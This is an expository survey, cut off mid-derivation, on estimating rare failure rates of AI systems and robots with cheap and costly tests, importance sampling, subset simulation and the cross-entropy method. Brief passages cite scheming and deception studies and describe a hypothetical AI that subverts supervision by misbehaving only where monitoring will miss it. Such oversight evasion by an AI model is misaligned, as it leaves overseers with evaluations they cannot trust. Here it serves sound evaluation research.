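# Estimating rare AI failure rates with cheap tests and carrying the estimates over to realistic ones

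## Why rare failures are hard to count, and what cheap and costly tests are

Rare-failure estimation is the part of AI evaluation that estimates how often a system fails when failures are too infrequent to count directly. The failure may be a self-driving car's collision, a walking robot's fall or a language model's harmful answer. Tests that closely reproduce the conditions of use are slow and costly, and failures are so rare that no affordable number of these tests would contain enough examples. Evaluators therefore also run cheap tests, which cost little per run but reproduce those conditions only roughly. Thousands of cheap tests show which situations tend to produce failures. Evaluators then run a few costly tests in those situations and correct the estimated failure rate for having deliberately chosen them.

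A system's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a case drawn from a stated distribution of cases, called the reference distribution, or p. For a car, p describes how often each mixture of road, weather and traffic comes up. Engineers typically design p from real-world data or expert knowledge (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). The failure rate is meaningful only with respect to p, since the same car will crash more often on ice than on dry suburban streets.

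The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* extends the idea to red teams, the people who attack a system to find its faults. A red team is a process that produces inputs, and the probability that it produces a catastrophic one can be above zero even if it found none. Finding an input that triggers a failure also does not establish how often the failure occurs, a point that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make about red teaming in general in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

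### How many runs direct sampling needs

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo, which means drawing N cases from the reference distribution, running the system on each, and dividing the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible repetitions equals the true rate. A single estimate can still be far off, and usually is when failures are rare, unless N is very large.

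A short calculation gives the size of the error. Write μ for the failure rate. Each test is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability μ, so the fraction of failures among N independent tests has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. The square root of that is the typical error, and dividing by μ expresses it relative to the rate itself:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

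The product Nμ is the number of failures the evaluator expects to see. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. If the true rate is one in a million, observing a hundred failures takes about 100 million runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that a 1% error at the same rate requires ten billion runs.

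For software that answers in a second, 100 million runs would take one machine about three years. That many runs are impractical in a realistic simulator. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested automated emergency braking in a detailed driving simulator at roughly 30 seconds per test, and at that speed 100 million tests would take one machine about 95 years. Physical trials are even less practical. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for the control software of a Go2 robot. That is about one failure per 2,800 simulated runs, so seeing a hundred failures would take about 280,000 runs. Fifty trials on a real robot with the same failure rate would have a less than 2% chance of producing even one failure.

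Direct sampling works when failures are only moderately rare. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them, or around 170 answers, which is enough to estimate the flagging rate with a relative error of about 8%. At the other extreme, Innes and Ramamoorthy imagine a car whose obstacle detector is right 99% of the time and which crashes only if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second, or 20 images in a row. If misses are independent, the failure rate is 0.01 to the power 20, or one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Assuming independence understates the failure rate, because a detector that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next. But even a rate many orders of magnitude higher would be too low to measure by counting failures.

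### What a run without failures shows

Often the count is zero. The formula above doesn't help then, because there is no estimate to attach an error to, but the runs still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is μ, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − μ)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−nμ</sup> for small μ. That chance falls to 5% when nμ reaches about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no failures is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures.

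Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which such a bound can't show whether retraining made a model fail less often. They further trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs of either the original or the retrained model typically contain no failures, so the bound is 0.15% for both. The retraining did help, but Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to see the difference.

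Published safety evaluations contain zeros of this kind. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an anti-scheming study that found no misgrading, one type of misbehavior, in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 930. They also cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review. A reader needs the number of runs to turn that figure into a bound.

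The bound also covers only the distribution that the evaluator sampled. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an AI system that intends to subvert human supervision and acts harmfully only in situations where supervision will predictably miss it. An ordinary benchmark with a small sample would very likely contain no such situations.

Whether a bound of one in 930 is reassuring depends on how much people use the system. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Suppose a billion people each send one request a day and the failure rate is one in a million. The expected number of failures is 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 1,000 a day. A test of 2,800 runs with no failures could not rule out a million failures a day.

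Language models with nearly the same accuracy can have substantially different failure rates. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on variants of school mathematics problems and found that failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 even among models with accuracy above 99.9%.

### What makes a test cheap or costly

Fidelity is how closely a test reproduces the real thing. In engineering, *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one that estimates the output as accurately as the task requires, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately, usually with fewer resources. Fidelity therefore depends on the purpose. It is also a matter of degree, and *SAVME* (2023) notes that simulators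 often have dozens of settings that affect it. It helps evaluators to know how a cheap test falls short, because different shortcomings need different remedies.

Sometimes a cheap test is only noisier than a costly one, so its results are right on average but unreliable on any one occasion. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation with 50 runs for each of 54 robot task variants, 2,700 in all. Drawing six runs per variant from that pool 10,000 times gave an average score of 34.59, the same as the full pool. But the middle 95% of those smaller evaluations ranged from 30.65 to 38.51, and the first six recorded runs of each variant gave 36.55. More runs per variant would narrow that range.

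Running a cheap test more times does not make it more realistic. In the driving experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, the costly version of the braking test feeds the car's software simulated laser-scanner readings and moves the car by rigid-body physics. The cheap version gives the software the exact positions of the obstacles and moves the car by a simple formula. Across their experiments, the cheap tests ran between 1.8 and 4 times faster, a fairly modest saving. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both versions, and the verdicts matched in 78.5% of them for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

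Those percentages make the cheap simulator look better than it is. Nearly all the matches were scenarios that both versions passed as safe, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. A simulator that passed everything would match the costly one on every safe scenario but find no failures. The precision and recall that Sorokin and colleagues report imply that each simulator reproduced only between 6.5% and 25.4% of the other's failures. It is less clear whether the cheap simulator misses more failures than it falsely reports. They write that it does, but their precision and recall figures imply the reverse.

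Even small simplifications can make a low-fidelity simulator's results differ from a high-fidelity one's. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) built low-fidelity simulators that advanced in steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, or that rounded every quantity to one decimal place. They warn of spurious failures, which occur in the low-fidelity simulator but not in the system itself.

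With language models, a single chat prompt needs only one reply, while a long agent task, in which the model works through many steps with real tools such as a file system or a web service, needs an environment that responds to everything the model does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that keeps the opening of a past conversation fixed, has a new model write the next reply, and audits the result. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using this method before releases. Tool use remains the hardest case, because the evaluator may have to reconstruct outside data that has changed since the original conversation. A single reply may already be a realistic test of a model that people only chat with, but it is a rough substitute for a realistic test of an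 agent with access to a company's files.

A test can also be cheap because of how it is graded. In one experiment in *Beyond Static Bias* (2026), the costly test checks a model's answer against a reference label, and the cheap test has a weaker model grade the answer.

A cheap test may also run a different system from the one being evaluated. Koren and colleagues switched off the module that tracks pedestrians, which saves computing time but leaves the car reacting to raw, noisy measurements. Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the obstacle detector because it had been trained on photographs of real traffic, and simulated images look so different that its mistakes on them would indicate little about its mistakes on the road. In its place they used a surrogate, a model fitted to predict whether the real detector would see an obstacle, given the obstacle's distance, type and visibility. A failure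 in this simulation is evidence about the real car only to the extent that the surrogate makes mistakes in the same situations as the detector.

Peherstorfer and colleagues argue against running the cheap test alone, because we then typically don't know how inaccurate the final answer is. The methods they survey therefore also use the costly model.

### Sampling where failures are common

The simplest way to combine the two tests is to let the cheap one decide where the costly one looks. Suppose the cheap runs suggest that a car fails mostly at night in the rain. The evaluator can then draw costly cases from a proposal distribution, written q, in which rainy nights are common. The raw share of failures will now be far too high, and the technique for undoing the distortion is importance sampling. It rests on one identity, in which F(x) is 1 if case x ends in failure and 0 if it does not, and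 E stands for the average over cases drawn from the distribution in the subscript:

$$\mu = E_p[F(x)] = E_q\left[F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

We sample cases from q instead of p, and weight each failure by p/q, the probability of that case in real use divided by its probability in the test. This ratio is called the importance weight.

Suppose rainy nights make up one case in 1,000 under p and half the cases under q, with everything else about the cases unchanged. Each rainy night then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 1,000 costly runs sampled from q contain 30 failures, all on rainy nights, the estimated failure rate under p is 30 × 0.002/1,000, or 6 in 100,000. Sampling directly from p would take about 500,000 runs to produce 30 failures.

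The identity holds only if q gives some chance to every failure that p can produce. If q left out dry roads, the estimated failure rate there would be zero even if failures occurred. If q includes dry roads but samples them less often than p does, a single failure there can change the estimate a lot. In the example, an ordinary case has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure on a dry road would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it more than thirty times larger. The discussion of reweighting covers why the weighted estimate is still unbiased and how far its variance can grow.

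### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The right choice of q depends on what makes the failure rare. If a language model fails once in a million requests, one request in a million may reliably make it fail, or every request may carry a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer. Direct sampling with a fresh request each time gives the same expected count in both cases. An evaluator who repeatedly ran the same thousand prompts would eventually measure the failure rate in the second case but would almost certainly never see a failure in the first.

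Kim and colleagues found failures concentrated on rare inputs. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when one fraction was 2/7. The model tended to get the same multiplication wrong each time. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts removed the random errors and made the pattern clearer.

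Rare-output failures appear when a model answers the same request many times, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

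That 74% is a share of requests, so it gives little information about the rate for any one of them. It is also sensitive to errors by the automatic judge that labeled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests through those errors alone. The same procedure gave only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that the judge makes this error less often than once in 10,000 answers, at least on that model's answers.

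Both sources of rarity can act at once. If r(x) is the chance of failure given input x, the overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over the reference distribution. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) treats a failure as needing both a rare input and, given that input, a rare trace (the course of events that follows). An input that comes up once in 1,000 cases and then leads to failure once in 1,000 tries contributes one failure per million runs. A proposal that changes only the inputs can select that input every time, but still produces only one failure per 1,000 runs on average. Raising that rate requires changing the probabilities of the system's own random choices, which for a language model means sampling from an altered version of the model.

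## Choosing what to carry over from the cheap test

In the rainy-night example, the evaluator used cheap runs only to decide where to look, and used expensive runs to determine which cases were failures. An evaluator could also use the cheap test's failure rate unchanged, correct that rate by comparing the two tests case by case, or extrapolate a trend in the cheap results to estimate a rate too low to measure. Each choice requires a different assumption.

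| Carried over | What has to hold | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate | Both tests have the same failure rate | The estimate is wrong by an unknown amount, and more cheap runs don't help |
| The proposal distribution | The proposal covers every kind of failure in the costly test | A poor fit costs precision; a missing kind of failure usually makes the estimate too low |
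| Paired outcomes, used as a correction | Both tests can run the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones | The correction removes little of the random error |
| A trend | The trend continues as far as the target | The error grows with the distance to the target |

### What each choice assumes

Carrying over the rate takes the least work, since it needs no realistic runs. The rate can be right even if the two tests disagree on individual cases. For example, a simulator could miss half the real failures but report an equal number of false ones. But the cheap test alone can't show whether these errors cancel, which is why the methods that Peherstorfer and colleagues survey also use the more accurate model.

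Carrying over a proposal distribution is safer because the realistic test still grades every case. Engineers call this multifidelity importance sampling. In *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out that errors in the cheap test then affect only the estimate's efficiency. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every case the reference distribution can produce.

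An altered version of a language model nearly always meets that condition technically, because language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability. The resulting estimate can still be far off. Reichherzer and colleagues altered a code-writing model until insecure code became common, then reweighted batches of 1,024 answers to estimate how often the unaltered model fails. On one task, the batch contained none of the failing programs they had found by direct sampling, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from roughly 50 to 120 times too low, so the interval didn't reveal the error. On another task where the batch contained none of the failures found by direct sampling, a single rare failure carried a huge weight and the estimate came out 11 times too high. An unbiased estimator can be far too low on most runs if it is far too high on a few.

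Yang and colleagues call the problem under-coverage and note that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal makes failures more frequent overall. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that coverage alone does not guarantee finite variance.

A proposal also depends on what counted as a failure when the evaluator built it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested two proposal-based methods on a small story-writing model and scored the stories' toxicity automatically. Both methods targeted stories scoring at least 5, and their average estimates were within 8% of the rate from direct sampling. When they reused the same samples to estimate the rate of stories scoring at least 3, both averages were about 60% too low. An evaluator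 risks the same error if the cheap grader flags only blatant failures and the costly grader also flags subtle ones.

Paired outcomes come from running both tests on the same cases. Suppose 1,000 shared cases give a failure rate of 3.1% in the realistic test and 2.6% in the cheap one, while 100,000 other cheap runs give 2.0%. The shared cases were harder than usual, raising the cheap test's failure rate by 0.6 percentage points. The evaluator subtracts those 0.6 points from the realistic test's 3.1% and reports 2.5%. The cheap result is used as a control variate, a quantity that cancels part of the random error in another. Sim2Val applies this method to paired simulated and real results.

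The cheap test can be wrong on average without biasing the corrected estimate. Its usefulness depends, as Chaudhuri and Willcox stress, on how well its failure verdicts correlate with those of the realistic test. That correlation can be weak even when the underlying measurements move together. For example, a simulator that overestimates every stopping distance by two meters correlates perfectly with the true distance, but it reports a collision whenever the real car stops with less than two meters to spare.

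When failures are rare and equally common in both tests, the correlation between verdicts is roughly the share of failures that the tests have in common. The variance formula in *Multifidelity uncertainty quantification with models based on dissimilar parameters* (Zeng, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) implies that the correction can remove at most a fraction of the variance equal to the square of that correlation. If each test fails 1% of cases and half of those failures coincide, pairing saves at most a quarter of the realistic runs, even though the verdicts agree on 99% of cases. If 90% of failures coincide, that limit rises to about 80%. An estimate that needs 100 million realistic runs with direct sampling would then still need at least 20 million or so, so pairing alone doesn't make very rare failures practical to measure.

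An evaluator can extrapolate a trend by measuring the failure rate where failures are common, tracking how fast it falls as conditions approach the target, and assuming the trend continues. Suppose the rate falls tenfold per step over the measurable range, and the target is four steps further on. If the rate falls only eightfold per step over those four steps, the estimate will be about 2.4 times too low. Logit Path Extrapolation applies this idea to language models, with steps that lead from a less safe version of a model back to the model itself.

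Reichherzer and colleagues also extrapolated from the batches they had reweighted. On the task where reweighting was 77 times too low, extrapolation was only 31% too high. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly sampled rate, but one was five times too high and another was eight times too low. In the case where extrapolation was five times too high, reweighting was off by only 32%, because the altered model did produce 90% of the failures that direct sampling had found. Measuring that share requires the direct sample that both methods are meant to replace, so an evaluator can't use it to choose between them.

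### Matching the inputs of the two tests

Reweighting needs the ratio p/q for every case that the costly test runs, and pairing needs cases that both tests can run. Often the inputs don't line up. Suppose both simulators include rain and darkness, but only the costly one includes dirt on the car's laser scanner. Cheap runs can suggest how often to sample rainy nights, but they contain no information about dirt. The evaluator should therefore let dirt occur as often as it does in real use, given the weather. Write x for the variables that both tests share and z for those found only in the costly test. The weight is then

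$$\frac{p(x)\,p(z\mid x)}{q(x)\,p(z\mid x)}=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The unshared variables cancel because the evaluator has left their distribution unchanged. If 5% of scanners are dirty on rainy nights, 5% of the rainy-night runs should have a dirty scanner. If the scanner were always clean, the test would give the failure rate only for cars with clean scanners. The evaluator can make the scanner dirty in half the runs, but those runs then need a further weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the clean ones need a further weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

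Many engineering simulators handle this automatically. In *AL-SPCE* (2025), a method for simulators with built-in randomness, the evaluator samples the inputs and the simulator redraws its hidden variables on each run. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) shows that the best proposal samples x in proportion to p(x)√r(x), where r(x) is the chance of failure given x. Because of the hidden randomness, even this proposal leaves some random error in the estimate, unless every x either always fails or never does.

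The remaining error can be large. In the earlier example, an input comes up once in 1,000 cases and then leads to failure once in 1,000 tries. If no other input causes failures, even the best proposal over x needs about 100,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10%. The wind-turbine simulator in Chen and Choe's case study takes about a minute per run. At that speed, 100,000 runs would take about 69 days on one machine.

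A variable found only in the cheap test is easier to handle, because the evaluator can average over it when fitting the proposal and then ignore it.

Unshared variables harm pairing more, because they weaken the correlation between the models. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a supersonic nozzle. The detailed model is three-dimensional and its oval exit has two radii, while the simpler model is two-dimensional and has only one. If both radii matter equally and nothing else varies, the simpler model can account for only about half of the variation in exit pressure, and pairing can at best halve the variance. A shared variable can also affect the two models differently. If the exit is circular, both models use a single radius, but the exit area is proportional to the square of the radius in the detailed model and to the radius itself in the simpler one.

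Zeng and colleagues look for the few combinations of inputs that account for most of the variation in each model's output, and sample both models along those shared combinations instead of matching variables by name. A rough linear fit to a set of runs is enough to find the combinations. *Multi-fidelity modeling with different input domain definitions using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes an older remedy, space mapping, in which a formula translates the high-fidelity model's inputs into inputs for the low-fidelity model so that the two models' results are as close as possible. This works only if the models follow similar trends.

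Sometimes no formula connects results on the cheap test to results on realistic tasks. A single chat prompt and a long agent task, for example, may share only their subject. The evaluator can then label both by subject and use the cheap test's results to decide how often to sample each label. Within each label, the evaluator draws agent tasks in proportion to their frequency in real use. If finance makes up 2% of real use and 40% of the sampled agent tasks, each finance task gets a weight of 0.05. Labels unrelated to the agent's failures won't bias the estimate, but sampling by them can make it less precise than sampling directly from real use.

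### RareTrap's reference distribution

All these weights have p in the numerator, and p is hard to write down for prompts to a language model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by constructing their own distribution. Their method, RareTrap, generates prompts from a second language model, which supplies only a vocabulary and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model. They call this second model a surrogate, although it doesn't predict any test results.

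To make a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A fixed linear map turns them into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, and RareTrap replaces each point with the nearest token. The 40 tokens, decoded into text, are the prompt. The procedure does not ensure that they form a sentence. The same 200 numbers always give the same prompt, so the distribution of prompts is explicit and repeatable. RareTrap needs only answers from the model under test, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts.

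Several token sequences can produce the same text, so the probability of a prompt is the sum of their probabilities. An evaluator who reweights prompts has to use that sum for both p and q, or compute both on the token sequences instead.

Eshra and colleagues studied two kinds of failure, over-generation and degenerate repetition. An answer counts as over-generation if it has at least 20,000 tokens. It counts as degenerate repetition if it scores at least 0.99 on a scale that approaches 1 as an answer repeats the same short runs of tokens. They tested ten models with downloadable weights for both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for over-generation only.

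### Nested severity levels

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap puts the over-generation rate at 3.35 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 300,000 prompts to see a hundred failures at that rate. RareTrap used 3,700. It relies on subset simulation, an engineering method from 2001 that splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. Let F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with F<sub>m</sub> the failure itself:

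$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1})$$

RareTrap sets the levels as it goes. In the Claude run, it began with 1,000 random prompts. The 100 with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens, became the starting points for the next level. From each, RareTrap took nine steps. At each step it slightly changed the 200 numbers underlying the prompt and sent the new prompt to Claude. It kept the new prompt if the answer still had at least 878 tokens, and otherwise counted the old one again. A standard acceptance rule preserves the numbers' original distribution, so the resulting 1,000 prompts represent that distribution restricted to answers of 878 tokens or more.

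The longest tenth of answers at the second level had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth at the third had at least 8,118. At the fourth level, 335 of the 1,000 answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have produced about one failure.

The relative error of this estimate would be about 17% if all the prompts were independent, but it is probably larger because each prompt is a slightly changed version of the last. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, with five runs of each, and the average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95% interval in all four. They don't claim the same accuracy for failures much rarer than those in the comparison.

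Subset simulation needs a severity score that rises gradually toward failure, such as answer length. A yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate levels. Tied scores can also make the estimate too low. If a quarter of the answers are at or above the threshold because many have exactly the same length, the calculation still multiplies by 0.1. RareTrap doesn't correct for this. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two successive levels, and Eshra and colleagues report no estimate for that run.

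Engineers also combine nested levels with cheap tests and tests that take more compute. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe multilevel subset simulation, which moves to finer simulations as the events become more severe. Changing simulators can reintroduce the coverage problem, because a case that looks mild in the coarse simulation may drop out before it reaches the finer one, where it would have failed.

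### How the rate changes with the prompts

Eshra and colleagues ran eight of the models on two sets of prompts, one made from the model's own embeddings and one from those of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The over-generation rates were:

| Model under test | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
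| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron-Nano's rate differs by a factor of 59 between the columns, although the model and the definition of failure are the same. Even with the same surrogate, changing how random numbers are turned into tokens can greatly change the result. When Eshra and colleagues replaced their map with a simpler one that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, Nemotron-Nano's median answer length for prompts from its own embeddings fell from the limit of about 20,000 tokens to 592. A failure rate depends on both the system and the input distribution, so neither column gives a single over-generation rate for these models.

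Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures" and say these do not estimate how common the failures are in deployment. Phi-4-reasoning would be useless if it ran past 20,000 tokens on every request in real use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which also suggests that those prompts have little in common with ordinary requests. Coverage fails almost completely because the 40-token procedure has practically no chance of producing a typical request, so reweighting can't turn these rates into rates for real use.

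The rates are better suited to comparing models on identical prompts, as long as the surrogate, the map and the prompt length stay fixed. But the results may not carry over to other prompts. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the degenerate-repetition rates are close, at 5.7% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 5.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. With prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they are 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference.

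## Fitting a sampling distribution on the cheap test

The ideal proposal distribution would produce nothing but failures, in the same proportions as under the reference distribution:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{F(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

Under the ideal sampling distribution, every sampled case would fail and carry a weight of exactly μ, the failure rate, so a single run of the realistic test would be enough to find μ. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because defining it requires knowing μ and which cases fail, but runs of the cheap test can be used to approximate it.

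### Fitting a mixture to the cheap failures

In *Multifidelity importance sampling* (2016), Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues build the approximation from the cheap test's failures. Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox (2017), in *Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Draw n cases from the reference distribution p.
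2. Run the cheap test on all of them and keep the cases that fail.
3. Fit a probability distribution to those cases. This is the proposal q.
4. Draw m new cases from q, run the costly test on each, and weight each failure by p/q.

Step 3 usually uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own center, spread and share of the total. The expectation–maximization algorithm fits the mixture. It starts from a rough guess and divides each failure among the distributions according to how likely it is to have come from each one. It then recomputes each distribution's center and spread from its share of the failures, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

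Suppose a run of the cheap test takes one second, a run of the realistic test takes 30, and one case in 500 fails on each test. A hundred thousand cheap runs give about 200 failures for fitting q. If a third of the cases drawn from q then fail the realistic test, 1,000 realistic runs give over 300 failures. The total is 130,000 seconds, or a day and a half on one machine. Sampling directly with the realistic test would take about 17 days to produce 100 failures.

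If the cheap model is poor, the estimate is still unbiased, but the procedure can need a larger number of costly runs than direct sampling would. If no cheap run fails, Peherstorfer and colleagues sample directly from p instead.

An evaluator with several cheap models may not know which one is best. Peherstorfer and colleagues fit one proposal to each model and average the proposals. With k models, the mean squared error of the resulting estimate is at most k times that from the best model alone. Averaging three models therefore at most triples the error, whereas the increase from relying on a single bad model has no such limit.

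If a fast approximate model misses a failure region, the proposal distribution fitted to it will miss that region too. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, using a function of three inputs with six separate failure regions and a failure rate of about one in 1,000. Their approximate model was a surrogate fitted to 200 runs of the function. When they spread those runs evenly over the inputs, the surrogate often missed some of the regions, and additional runs of the function barely improved the estimate. They then spread out only 30 runs and placed the other 170 where the surrogate's predictions of failure were most uncertain. That surrogate identified most of the failing inputs, and the estimates were more accurate.

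### The cross-entropy method

Step 2 needs enough failures on the cheap test to fit a sampling distribution, and if failures are rare there too, collecting them takes too many runs. Peherstorfer noted in slides from 2017 that sampling a surrogate directly reduces the compute per run but not the number of runs.

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, reaches rare failures in stages. It needs a severity score s(x) that rises toward failure, with failure itself at some threshold γ. The evaluator starts with an easier threshold, fits a proposal to the cases that exceed it, samples from that proposal, and raises the threshold. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the update from one proposal to the next, where θ stands for the proposal's adjustable parameters:

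$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i)>\gamma_k\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q_{\theta_k}(x_i)}\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

The indicator **1** keeps only the cases above the current threshold γ<sub>k</sub>. The ratio p/q corrects for drawing them from the current proposal. The logarithm makes this an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, with each kept case weighted by p/q. In theory, the fit minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q\* to the new proposal, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

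The evaluator sets γ<sub>k</sub> so that a fixed share of the batch exceeds it, often 10% or 20%, and never sets it above γ.

A one-variable example shows the speed of this. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, let severity be x itself, and let failure mean x > 4, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. Use normal proposals with a standard deviation of 1, so that only the center moves, and keep the top 10% each time. With large batches, the stages are:

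| Stage | Center of the current proposal | Threshold | Center of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

In the third stage, the top 10% begins at 4.60, so the threshold is capped at 4. About 59% of draws from the final proposal are failures.

An evaluator can run all these stages on the cheap test and use the realistic test only for the final proposal. *Multifidelity Preconditioning of the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare Event Simulation* (Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox, 2018) uses a hierarchy of models that take less compute to run to find a good starting distribution for the cross-entropy method.

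### Learning from weaker agents

Like subset simulation, the cross-entropy method needs intermediate thresholds, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't provide. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated humanoid that either falls or stays up. A typical trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so testing it for as many again would have produced about three falls, too few to fit a sampling distribution.

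Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents instead. Earlier versions of the same agent fell more often, and the training records already contained the starting condition and outcome of every episode. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition x, how far along the agent was in training, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions. They left out the earliest episodes, when agents failed constantly. They then used the network's predictions for the final agent, written f(x), to choose the starting conditions for testing it.

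They use a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h, where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the agent. An earlier agent that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures for learning g. The network may still get h wrong for the final agent, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which cancels when the predictions are normalized into a probability distribution. The approach assumes that the final agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier agents failed. If it fails in a new way, the network has no examples of that failure to learn from.

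### Why the proposal uses a square root

Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), the rule Chen and Choe also derived for simulators with hidden randomness. Failures themselves occur in proportion to p(x)f(x), so sampling in that proportion may seem more natural.

To see where the square root comes from, write f for the true chance of failure. The weighted result of a run is p/q if it fails and zero otherwise. Its mean is μ whatever the proposal, so minimizing the variance means minimizing the mean square:

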